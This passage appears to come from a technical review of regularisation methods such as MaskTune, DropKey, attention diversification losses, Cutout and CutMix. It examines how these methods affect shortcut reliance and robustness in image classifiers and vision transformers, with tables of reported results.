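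Their clearest test of MaskTune uses handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In training, a small blue square appears in the corner of 99% of the images in the first class and 1% of those in the second. In the test images, the square appears only with the second class, so a network that relies on it gets nearly everything wrong. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy on these images, compared with 59.1% when the researchers masked random areas instead. Targeting the salient region works better here because a random area often misses the corner.

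The gains on photographs were smaller and usually came with a drawback. The table includes accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and shortcut where the network is least accurate. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the worst group is blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training images. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds.

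| Test | Ordinary training, % | MaskTune, % |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2 | 78.0 |
| CelebA, average | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds, average | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Nine ImageNet classes, original photographs | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Same, background removed | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Same, random background | 75.6 | 78.6 |

In all three data sets, accuracy fell on ordinary test images and rose where the shortcut was missing or misleading. MaskTune would therefore look harmful on a test set from the same source as the training images. Some of the apparent benefit on Waterbirds in other papers may come from errors in the data. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed images that showed more than one kind of bird and corrected the labels of land birds marked as water birds, ordinary training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the previously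 published 60%.

On the full ImageNet, which has no single known shortcut, MaskTune lowered accuracy slightly, from 78.9% to 78.2%. Some classes improved a great deal. Accuracy on "projectile, missile", for example, rose from 25% to 80%. Since overall accuracy fell, other classes must have lost at least as much in total. ImageNet also has a separate class called "missile", so part of that rise may only be predictions shifting between two nearly identical labels.

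MaskTune also assumes that one round of masking is enough to make the network switch to a reliable clue. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested this by adding two coloured patches to the digits as separate shortcuts. Accuracy on the misleading test images was 18.6% after ordinary training and only 24.7% after one round of masking, probably because the network switched from one patch to the other. A second round, which kept the first masks in place, raised accuracy to 97.0%.

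## Can a vision transformer's attention be spread out, and does that help?

Most of the methods described so far were designed for convolutional networks, where they can hide only pixels or activations. In a vision transformer, a training method can also remove or penalise attention weights. It is less clear that transformers need this. Bertoin and colleagues report that transformers did not narrow during training as convolutional networks did. But other researchers have found transformers in which nearly all tokens attend to the same few patches.

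To build an attention row, a layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $o_i$ is the attention output for token $i$. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel with different learned weights and combines the results.

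In *DropKey*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) suggest why attention rows become concentrated. In their simplified model, training adjusts the attention weights and the values until the output matches a target. Each value's gradient is proportional to its attention weight, so a token with weight 0.7 gets a gradient seven times as large as a token with weight 0.1. The value of the token with the larger weight becomes useful sooner, which raises that token's weight further. This resembles gradient starvation, with a few tokens in place of the easy feature.

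### Dropping weights, keys or patches

Ordinary attention dropout sets some weights to zero after the softmax. Suppose a token attends to three patches with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and dropout removes the first. The remaining weights sum to 0.3. The usual correction scales them up by a fixed factor, regardless of which weight dropout removed.

DropKey removes the key before the softmax by setting its matching score to minus infinity. The softmax then divides all the attention between the two remaining patches, which get 0.67 and 0.33. Over many passes, this makes the average weights in the row more even. The table shows these averages at a drop rate of 0.3, leaving out the rare passes in which all three keys are dropped.

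| Original weight | Average with ordinary dropout, after correction | Average with DropKey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Li, Hu and colleagues prove that DropKey always scales down a large weight more than a small one. The proof concerns the weights during training, when keys are missing. The network could still learn sharper scores to compensate, which would show at test time, when every key is back. Their measurements suggest that this did not happen, since on CIFAR-100 the entropy of the class token's attention row rose with ordinary dropout and rose further with DropKey.

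DropKey improved ImageNet accuracy only slightly. In four networks of two transformer designs, T2T and VOLO, DropKey at the better of two drop rates raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points over training without attention dropout. Ordinary attention dropout changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 points in either direction.

On CIFAR-100, the T2T-19 network reached 80.1% with DropKey and 78.6% with ordinary dropout, but that lead depended on two other training choices. Li, Hu and colleagues added a final training stage without dropping, so that the network could adjust to having all its keys. Without that stage, the lead was 0.8 points instead of 1.5. They also lowered the drop rate from layer to layer, and with a constant rate the lead was only 0.3 points.

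They also removed patches from the test images. With half the patches missing, T2T-19 reached 73.1% with no attention dropout, 73.9% with ordinary dropout and 75.8% with DropKey. DropKey led ordinary dropout by 1.9 points, but it already led by 1.6 points on whole images. With 90% of the patches missing, the lead grew to 2.5 points.

Dropping the keys of neighbouring patches together made results worse. For T2T-14, accuracy fell from 79.2% with scattered keys to 78.7% with 3 × 3 blocks and 77.5% with 5 × 5 blocks, the opposite of what Ghiasi and colleagues found for DropBlock in convolutional networks. One difference may be that DropKey draws a separate mask for each token. Other tokens can still attend to a patch that is masked for one token and pass its information on in the next layer, so even dropping a block removes no information from the network.

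Training withholds a patch completely only if it discards the patch's token before the first layer. *PatchDropout* (Liu, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2022) discards tokens at random, after adding position information to each one so that the remaining tokens still carry their original positions. Keeping half the patches halved the computation for a base-sized transformer and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.17 points, from 83.17%. Keeping a tenth lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

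PatchDropout has a modest regularising effect. When Liu and colleagues kept a random share of the patches, between 50% and 100%, on each pass, accuracy rose from 83.17% to 83.32% on ImageNet and from 93.33% to 93.57% on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. These networks had already trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set of images, which left less room for a regulariser to help. Networks trained on partial images were also more robust to missing patches in the test images.

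The saved computation can be more useful than the regularisation. With about the same amount of computation, a network given a random quarter of each 224 × 224 image reached 81.0% on ImageNet, compared with 77.7% for one given whole 112 × 112 images.

### Token overfocusing

Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, examined a layer's full attention matrix, in which column $j$ shows how much each token attends to token $j$. In the last layer of FAN, a transformer designed for robustness, they saw a few strong vertical lines, because each token attended to only a few others and nearly all tokens attended to the same ones. They call this token overfocusing and report it in several other transformers.

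They were concerned that the network depends on these few tokens even though the tokens are unstable. When they added noise to a photograph, an entirely different set of tokens became important. They proposed two remedies, one for the columns and one for the rows.

Token-aware average pooling, the remedy for the columns, mixes information from each token's neighbourhood into the token before attention. By default it has four branches. One leaves the token unchanged, and the other three average it with neighbours at wider and wider spacing. A small predictor chooses the branch weights for each token, and the module adds up the weighted results. A token from an uninformative patch can then include useful information from nearby patches. Averaging every token over a fixed 3 × 3 neighbourhood lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.9% to 83.6%, while the version that adapts to each token raised it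 to 84.3%.

### The attention diversification loss

For the rows, Guo and colleagues add a penalty when different tokens attend to the same places. Let $A_i$ be the attention row of token $i$ and $N$ the number of tokens. The attention diversification loss for one layer is

$$\hat A_i=\mathbb 1\big(A_i\ge\tau/N\big)\odot A_i,\qquad \bar A=\frac1N\sum_i\hat A_i,\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\|\hat A_i\|\,\|\bar A\|}$$

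The first step sets small weights to zero. With $\tau=2$ and 196 tokens, it keeps only weights of at least 2/196 (about 1%), twice an even share. Without this step, the many tiny weights in every row would add up and make unrelated rows look similar. The last step takes the cosine similarity between each row and the average row, which needs $N$ comparisons instead of one for every pair of rows. Training then minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of this loss over all layers, with $\lambda=1$.

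Comparing rows with their average has a side effect, because each row is part of the average. Suppose every token attends to one token only, and no two choose the same one. The rows have nothing in common, so the similarity of any pair is zero. But the average row has $1/N$ in every position and a length of $1/\sqrt N$, while each row has a length of 1 and a dot product of $1/N$ with the average. The loss is therefore

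$$\frac{1/N}{1\times 1/\sqrt N}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

For 196 tokens this is 1/14, or 0.07. The same formula gives the loss for other patterns:

| Pattern among 196 tokens | Entropy of each row | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to itself | 0 | 0.07 |
| Each token attends equally to ten, and all receive equal attention | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| All tokens attend to the same one | 0 | 1 |
| All tokens attend equally to the same ten | 2.3 | 1 |

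The loss falls when attention rows differ from one another, but not when each row is broader. Widening each row from one token to ten leaves the loss at 1 when all tokens share the same targets, and raises it from 0.07 to 0.23 when they do not.

Training moved attention towards the pattern in the top row of the table. In networks trained with the loss alone, Guo and colleagues saw a strong diagonal in the attention matrix: tokens attended mostly to themselves, so each took in less from the rest of the image. They also found that attention changed much less when they added noise to the image. But a token that attends mostly to itself will do so whatever the image contains, so a stable attention matrix need not mean that the network uses more reliable evidence.

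The effect on accuracy is clearer. The table shows results for FAN and for RVT, another transformer designed for robustness. Mean corruption error is calculated by dividing the model's error on each ImageNet-C corruption by AlexNet's, then averaging the results. Lower values are better.

| Network | Added to training | ImageNet accuracy, % | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-A accuracy, % | ImageNet-R accuracy, % |
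|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | nothing | 83.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 52.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | pooling | 84.3 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 53.9 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | diversification loss | 84.0 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 42.3 | 54.6 |
| RVT-B | nothing | 82.6 | 46.8 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| RVT-B | diversification loss | 82.6 | 45.2 | 30.8 | 49.8 |

The gain in accuracy on in-distribution data comes from the pooling. The loss by itself hardly changes this accuracy, but it improves every measure of robustness to distribution shift by 1 to 2 points.

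Guo and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no range across runs, and they compared settings on ImageNet-C itself. FAN's corruption error was 45.1, 44.4, 45.5 and 45.8 with the threshold $\tau$ at 1, 2, 3 and 5, respectively. All four improved on the baseline of 46.1, but the published gain of 1.7 comes from the best of them. The penalty can also be too strong, as robustness was much worse at $\lambda=10$ than at $\lambda=1$.

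### Sharp rows and similar rows

Token overfocusing means that each attention row is concentrated and that the rows resemble each other. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured these two properties separately and found that one can increase while the other decreases.

The study used a small vision transformer, ViT-S, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A teacher network first learned to reconstruct images with most of their patches missing. Ponnock then trained classifiers in three ways, with three random seeds each. The first group started from random weights. The second started from the teacher's weights, which is ordinary fine-tuning. The third also started from random weights, but had an extra loss that made every head copy the teacher's attention, a method called attention distillation.

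In the table, row similarity is the quantity in the attention diversification loss, calculated for each head. The number of tokens is $e$ to the power of the entropy, which is how many tokens a row with that entropy would cover if its attention were spread evenly over them.

| Training | Entropy of a row | Equivalent number of tokens | Row similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention distillation | 3.61 | 37 | 0.468 |
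| Fine-tuning | 4.14 | 63 | 0.513 |
| Random start | 4.34 | 77 | 0.584 |

Before the experiments, Ponnock registered the prediction that distilled attention would be more overfocused than fine-tuned attention. The distilled networks had the most concentrated attention rows but also the least similar ones, so the prediction held for concentration within rows and failed for repetition across them. Earlier results that researchers attributed to overfocusing may also need to be sorted by these two properties.

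Broad attention rows did not indicate robustness here either. The networks trained from random weights had the broadest rows but kept about 42% of their accuracy on shifted test images, compared with 49% for fine-tuned networks and for those distilled to the end. Starting from random weights has other disadvantages, so this does not show that broad rows are harmful.

*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) uses separate measures for how far away a head attends and how selective it is, because a head that attends to nearby patches can spread its attention evenly over them or fix it on one.

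### The 2026 dose test

Ponnock also tested the registered prediction that making rows less similar improves robustness, by adding the attention diversification loss to attention distillation at four strengths, with three seeds each. Robustness was accuracy on shifted images divided by ordinary accuracy on the same classes, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

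Training time could have distorted the comparison. The stopping rule ended the three distilled runs without the penalty at epochs 145, 220 and 290, and the networks that trained longer were more robust. Ponnock therefore saved each network every five epochs and compared versions with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. One comparison paired each penalised network with the unpenalised one from the same seed, at an accuracy level suited to that pair. The other compared all networks at about 82.5% accuracy.

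| Weight of the loss | Change in row similarity | Change in robustness, pairs matched separately, points | Change in robustness, all near 82.5%, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | −0.29 | −0.57 |
| 0.3 | −0.0038 | +0.75 | +0.82 |
| 1 | −0.0100 | +0.23 | −0.37 |
| 3 | −0.0247 | −0.03 | −0.55 |

Row similarity fell steadily as the dose increased. At the highest dose, it had fallen by just over half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned networks. Distilled networks already had less similar rows, so this moved them further from the fine-tuned value. The average entropy of the rows hardly changed, which confirms that the loss acts on similarity across rows and not on sharpness within them. Ordinary accuracy did not fall, and average robustness stayed within 1 point of the unpenalised networks at every dose, with no trend.

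Differences within single pairs ranged from −3.8 to +2.4 points, and the 95% intervals across seeds extend 2.6 to 7.7 points either side of the averages. Ponnock concludes that there was no detectable response, and argues that the flat averages rule out a steady effect of about 1 point. The first claim is safe, but the second seems too strong given three seeds and such wide intervals.

The result does not flatly contradict that of Guo and colleagues, whose loss raised FAN's accuracy from 39.6% to 41.4% on ImageNet-A and from 52.7% to 54.2% on ImageNet-R. As shares of ordinary accuracy, both gains are about 2 points, which would fit inside even the narrowest of Ponnock's intervals.

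The loss also had less room to change the attention in the dose test, because a strong distillation term held every head close to the teacher's attention. Even the highest dose lowered row similarity only from about 0.47 to 0.44. In the experiments with FAN and RVT, nothing tied the attention to a teacher, and the loss could produce the diagonal pattern. Ponnock did not add the loss to networks trained from random weights, although these had the most similar rows to begin with and would have been closer to the original use. Ponnock also used smaller networks and a smaller training set, and applied the loss to each head, whereas the released code from Guo and colleagues averages the heads first.

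The main tests also differed. Guo and colleagues tuned and judged the loss largely on artificial corruptions, whereas Ponnock tested corruptions on only one seed, at two doses of the penalty. Those two networks kept 71.0% and 69.5% of their accuracy on corrupted images. With the same seed and no penalty, the network kept 64.5% when training stopped early and 70.7% when it ran to the end, so the length of training mattered more than the penalty.

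The dose test shows that row similarity can change considerably without a visible change in robustness, at least in small networks that copy a teacher's attention. Ponnock suggests that robustness depends on the features that tokens carry rather than on where they attend, but did not measure the features directly.

### Penalties on the breadth of a row

Other researchers instead adjust how sharp the attention is, but they disagree about whether to concentrate it or spread it out. *A Scalable AI Driven, IoT Integrated Cognitive Digital Twin* (2025) proposes a penalty for transformers that analyse brain scans. It subtracts the average entropy of the attention rows from the training loss, so that each token attends to many patches. The stated aim is to imitate a radiologist who looks over the whole scan.

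*Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) instead trains each token to attend to fewer keys. Its transformer reached 80.1% accuracy with 75% sparse attention, and the paper reports better robustness to corruptions. The remaining attention overlapped well with the objects in the images (0.73, compared with 0.41 for a simpler sparsity penalty), and the paper attributes the robustness to this focus. If so, which tokens receive attention matters more than how many do. The two papers' tasks and networks differ too much to show which approach is better, but the second paper is evidence against treating concentrated attention as a fault in itself.

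Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, use "regularising" differently, to mean filtering noise from a trained network's attention scores. They run the network on random pixels with the same colour statistics as the image, then set to zero any attention score that such noise could have produced. This makes the attention map sparser without changing the network or its predictions.

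### Making the heads differ

The heads of a layer, like its rows, can duplicate each other. In the FAN network, the average similarity between different heads' attention was 0.63, and it fell to 0.27 when Guo and colleagues used both of their remedies.

Penalising this similarity directly does little for ordinary accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Principle of Diversity*, tested two penalties that push the attention maps of different heads towards being orthogonal (having dot products of zero). For a small transformer on ImageNet, one raised accuracy from 79.78% to 79.90% and the other to 80.03%. Penalising similarity between token vectors, both within and between layers, helped more, adding about 0.4 points on its own. With token-vector penalties already in place, adding an attention penalty brought only another 0.1 points.

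Two methods from late 2026 make the heads different from each other and each head more focused. *CARE* (Wen, Shao and Lei, 2026) adds one penalty on the similarity between heads and another on the entropy of the four heads with the strongest peaks. The task is to tell apart closely related classes, where the answer may depend on a small detail. On 200 bird species, *CARE* reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for the closest earlier method, but it also learns from an auxiliary teacher, so the gain cannot be attributed to the penalties alone.

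In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) train a transformer on unlabelled images. They choose a random box in each image and find the heads that attend most to it. The network then processes the whole image using only those heads, and its output must match that of a teacher network that sees only the contents of the box. A second loss does the reverse, so the teacher sees the image with the box masked and the network uses the heads that attend outside the box.

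Most heads attended to the centre of the image when the model was trained without these losses. Adding them led individual heads to focus on different places and raised the overlap between the combined attention map and the object from 63.7% to 67.3% on ImageNet photographs, but classification accuracy fell slightly. Nozawa and colleagues also found that the loss for the inside of the box made the combined map broader, even though the individual heads concentrated on separate places.

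All these penalties act on where heads attend, but two heads can attend to different patches and still pick up the same clue, or to the same patch and pick up different ones. Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, therefore compare what the heads respond to. For each head $i$ and token $n$, they compute $g_{i,n}$, the gradient of the top class score with respect to that token, counting only the path through head $i$, and scale it to length 1. The penalty is

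$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{orth}}=\frac1N\sum_{i\ne j}\sum_n\big(g_{i,n}\cdot g_{j,n}\big)^2$$

It is zero when, at every token, the score depends on different directions of the token's vector through different heads.

They tested it on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. The label is the vehicle, but in 90% of the training images the digit also predicts it. On test images where the digit doesn't help predict the label, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 62.3%. On Waterbirds, a dataset with misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 83.4% to 83.9%, which is within the variation between runs.

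Separating the clues helped more when Nicolicioiu and colleagues could also discard the heads that used the shortcut. They kept only the head that did best on labelled images from the shifted source. With the penalty, this gave 70.1% on the joined images and 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 64.4% and 85.7% with ordinary training. They call these figures an upper bound because in practice nobody has labelled images from the shifted source for choosing the head.

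## Do the gains survive when the test images change?

Test images can differ from the training images in several ways, and a method that helps with one may hurt with another. Part of the object may be hidden, noise or blur may degrade the whole image, or a shortcut such as the background may point to the wrong class. If regularisation makes a network use more of the image, it should help when part of the object is hidden. It is much less clear whether it should also help against noise or a misleading background.

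### Missing parts

In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) covered the centre of each test image with a black square half the image's width and height. They tested a PyramidNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100, whole, % | CIFAR-100, centre hidden, % | ImageNet, whole, % | ImageNet, centre hidden, % |
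|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6 | 27.8 | 76.3 | 54.0 |
| Label smoothing | 83.3 | 25.6 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| Mixup | 84.4 | 43.2 | 77.4 | 55.8 |
| Cutout | 83.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| CutMix | 85.8 | 67.8 | 78.4 | 69.9 |

Networks trained with Cutout had an advantage in this test, because Yun and colleagues trained them on images with blank squares exactly as large as the test square. (The same six researchers wrote both papers and the networks appear to overlap, so the papers are not independent evidence.) CutMix is the better test because its training images contain no blank regions, and it came within half a point of Cutout on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues also varied the size of the square and, in a separate test, blanked everything outside it. Cutout and CutMix helped a great deal in both versions, and Mixup helped only a little.

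A network that is more accurate on whole images is not always better at classifying images with missing parts. ShakeDrop, a regulariser that adds noise inside a ResNet's layers, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy on whole images to 84.9% but lowered it to 21.3% when the centre of each image was hidden.

### Noise, blur and one-step attacks

The same networks were no more robust to corruption. Chun and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at five strengths each, to CIFAR-100 as well. They also tried a simple adversarial attack that shifts every pixel by 8/255 of the brightness range in whichever direction raises the loss.

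| Training | CIFAR-100, corrupted, % | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | CIFAR-100, attacked, % | ImageNet, attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.9 | 77.6 | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Label smoothing | 53.5 | 74.4 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| Mixup | 57.2 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 24.4 |
| Cutout | 48.4 | 78.0 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| CutMix | 50.2 | 78.3 | 11.1 | 31.0 |

On CIFAR-100, Cutout and CutMix lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 5 to 7 points, but on ImageNet they made almost no difference. Cutout reduced accuracy most on noisy images, from 25.4% to 10.2%. Cutout removes a square from the image and leaves the rest clean, whereas noise affects every region. Learning to use more regions therefore helps a network little if noise spoils the features in all of them.

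CutMix improves robustness to the one-step attack on ImageNet but reduces it on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing, which hides no part of the image, achieved most of the same gain on ImageNet, so CutMix's benefit there may come more from mixing labels than from removing image regions. A one-step attack is a weak test, and Chun and colleagues caution that none of these methods offers a provable defence.

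In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) describe a trade-off between two training methods. Cutout raises accuracy on clean images but not on noisy ones, while training on noisy images does the reverse. Their method adds noise inside one random square and leaves the rest of the image clean. It works like Cutout when the noise is strong enough to remove all information from the square, and becomes ordinary noise training when the square covers the whole image. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with each method.

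| Training | Clean accuracy, % | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Label smoothing | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Cutout | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| Noise on the whole image | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| DropBlock | 76.3 | 73.4 |
| Noise in one square | 76.0 | 71.4 |
| Noise in one square, with DropBlock | 75.7 | 70.8 |

Of the methods here that remove regions without adding noise, only DropBlock lowers the corruption error. The gain is 1.9 points, about what the attention diversification loss achieved in FAN. Cutout raised the error by about half a point in both studies, but their results for label smoothing differ. Training length may explain the difference, since Chun and colleagues trained for 300 epochs.

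On CIFAR-10, Cutout's effect depended on the network and the size of the square. With the usual 16 × 16 square, a Wide ResNet's corruption error stayed the same and that of a second network, Shake-Shake, fell by 9%. With another size of square, the Wide ResNet's error rose by 27%. Adding noise to one square, instead of using Cutout, lowered the Wide ResNet's corruption error by 20% and raised its clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%. On ImageNet, adding noise this way slightly lowered clean accuracy.

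### Two remedies for overinterpretation

In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues tried two ways of making CIFAR-10 networks need more of the image, and both enlarged the sufficient subsets. One was input dropout, which sets each pixel to zero with a probability of 20% during both training and testing. The other was ensembling, which averages the class scores of several networks trained from different random starting points.

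The table shows accuracy before and after each remedy. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected in much the same way as the original data.

| Network and remedy | CIFAR-10, % | CIFAR-10-C, % | CIFAR-10.1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, input dropout | 92.5 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 75.5 | 84.0 → 81.9 |
| ResNet18, input dropout | 95.2 → 94.2 | 75.1 → 80.4 | 88.9 → 86.3 |
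| VGG16, input dropout | 93.7 → 91.1 | 74.1 → 80.4 | 86.2 → 81.0 |
| ResNet18, ensemble of five | 95.2 → 96.1 | 75.1 → 77.0 | 88.9 → 90.3 |

Input dropout gained 5 to 6 points on corrupted images but lost 2 to 5 points on new, uncorrupted photographs (last column), a larger loss than on the original test set. The loss counts against Carter and colleagues' suggestion that input dropout disrupts the spurious patterns behind overinterpretation. A simpler explanation for the gain is that an image with a fifth of its pixels blanked looks like a noisy image, so the networks had trained on something close to the corrupted test images.

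The larger subsets are also hard to interpret. If pixel dropping stayed on during the search, it removed a fifth of the retained pixels on every run, so the network would have needed more of them to reach 99% confidence. The ensemble needs more pixels because a subset that gives one network high confidence rarely does the same for another. This can happen without any single member relying on more of the image than before. The ensemble did improve on all three test sets, but it took five times the computation.

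### Two shortcuts in every photograph

Noise and black squares obscure parts of an image without suggesting a wrong answer. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a data set for testing what happens when a cue does suggest the wrong answer. Each image has a car in the centre, a background scene and a second object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. City cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to things like fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, next to cows or horses.

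The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Only about 20 of the 8,000 images (0.25%) have both mismatched. The test images contain every combination equally often. Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls in each case, averaged over six runs, and the table converts these gaps back into accuracies. The first column weights the combinations by their frequency in training.

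| Training | Usual mix, % | Background misleads, % | Object misleads, % | Both mislead, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 36.5 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 26.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |

CutMix nearly tripled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background, from 15.3 to 45.0 percentage points, but more than halved the drop caused by a misleading object. When both were misleading, the network was right only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

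The area rule for CutMix labels probably explains both changes. The car fits in a square half as wide as the image and the object fits in one a quarter as wide, so the background fills at least 69% of the image. A label that depends only on area therefore gives the background most of the credit and the object very little. Similarly, in Oh and Yun's theoretical model, CutMix made every patch contribute equally, whether or not it held a useful feature.

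Li and colleagues also list Cutout among the methods that increase reliance on the background, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy with a misleading background fell by 0.3 points, equivalent to less than one of the roughly 125 test images involved. According to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), Cutout was applied with a probability of only 0.1, so it altered few training images.

Methods that target one known shortcut showed more clearly that reducing the loss from one shortcut can increase the loss from another. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups of images where the network does worst. With labels for the backgrounds only, it cut the loss from a misleading background from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss from a misleading object rose from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the objects only, the reverse happened.

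### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Li and colleagues found a comparable shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Larger models with more training data lost as little as 3 points, but none of those tested was immune.

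To measure reliance on the background, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto a random background. The table gives the points lost in each test. The first two columns show results from training the whole network with each method, and the last two show results from retraining only the final layer on top of fixed features.

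| Training | Watermark, whole network | Background, whole network | Watermark, final layer | Background, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.6 | 5.5 | 25.4 | 5.2 |
| Mixup | 12.3 | 5.1 | 24.9 | 5.6 |
| Cutout | 16.3 | 5.9 | 25.1 | 5.4 |
| CutMix | 19.5 | 6.3 | 25.8 | 5.7 |

When the whole network was trained, Cutout and CutMix reduced reliance on the watermark and slightly increased reliance on the background. The main paper gives different watermark losses for what seem to be the same networks (18.6 points for Mixup, 18.0 for Cutout and 14.8 for CutMix), so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. All three improve on ordinary training in both sets of figures. Retraining the final layer changed every figure by about half a point or less, which is too little to show much.

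Some of the reported increases in reliance on texture come from the way it is measured. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* uses the gap in accuracy between ordinary photographs and versions repainted in the style of artworks. With Cutout, this gap grew from 69.0 to 70.0 points only because accuracy on ordinary photographs rose. Accuracy on the repainted images was 7.1% with and without Cutout. With CutMix, it fell to 5.7%.

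Training on repainted images almost closed the texture gap, but adding the watermark then raised carton accuracy by 52 points, compared with 40 without repainting. Repainting changes the carton's texture but keeps the strokes of the watermark's characters, sometimes making them clearer. Li and colleagues avoided such side effects by training a separate final layer for each known shortcut and a classifier that decides how much weight each layer gets. This method reached 90.8% accuracy on UrbanCars when both cues were misleading, but it works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

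### Broader evidence can include the shortcut

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, supplies a theory of these side effects for a simplified linear classifier. Each cue $j$ has a strength $s_j$, which in one version of the theory is $\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$ for a cue that agrees with the label in a share $\rho_j$ of the training images. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.9. The classifier is correct when the total is positive:

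$$M=s_{\text{object}}+\sum_{j\ \text{agrees}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{misleads}}s_j$$

By the same arithmetic, a hidden cue adds nothing to the total, while a misleading one counts against the correct class. The cue strengths in this table are invented.

| Cues and strengths | Nothing changed | Car hidden | Background hidden | Background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Car 2, background 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
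| Car body 2, wheels 2, background 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The second network uses more of the image than the first and still classifies correctly when either cue is removed, but a misleading background causes it to make errors. The third also uses the background, but its evidence from the car is strong enough to outweigh a misleading one. Using more of the image therefore protects a network from a false cue only if the additional evidence comes mainly from the object. Methods that hide or mix regions at random cannot ensure this.

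These regularisers also don't make the shortcut a worse predictor. Covering the car with a square can make the network rely more on the alley behind it. CutMix pastes the car along with part of its background and labels both with the same class. To reduce the network's reliance on the background, training has to show it with the wrong class often enough, for example by replacing it with a random one.

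The rule also explains why removing reliance on one shortcut can reduce accuracy. Suppose the car has a strength of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. If only the background points to the wrong class, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and the classifier is correct. Once training has removed reliance on the watermark, the total is −1 and the classifier is wrong. The worst case, in which both shortcuts point to the wrong class, still improves from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls when training removes reliance on another shortcut, although accuracy on other groups can.

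The same pattern appeared with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes, added a watermark as a second shortcut, and then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with one or both shortcuts randomised.

| Randomised in training | Only watermark misleads, % | Only background misleads, % | Worst group, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
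| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

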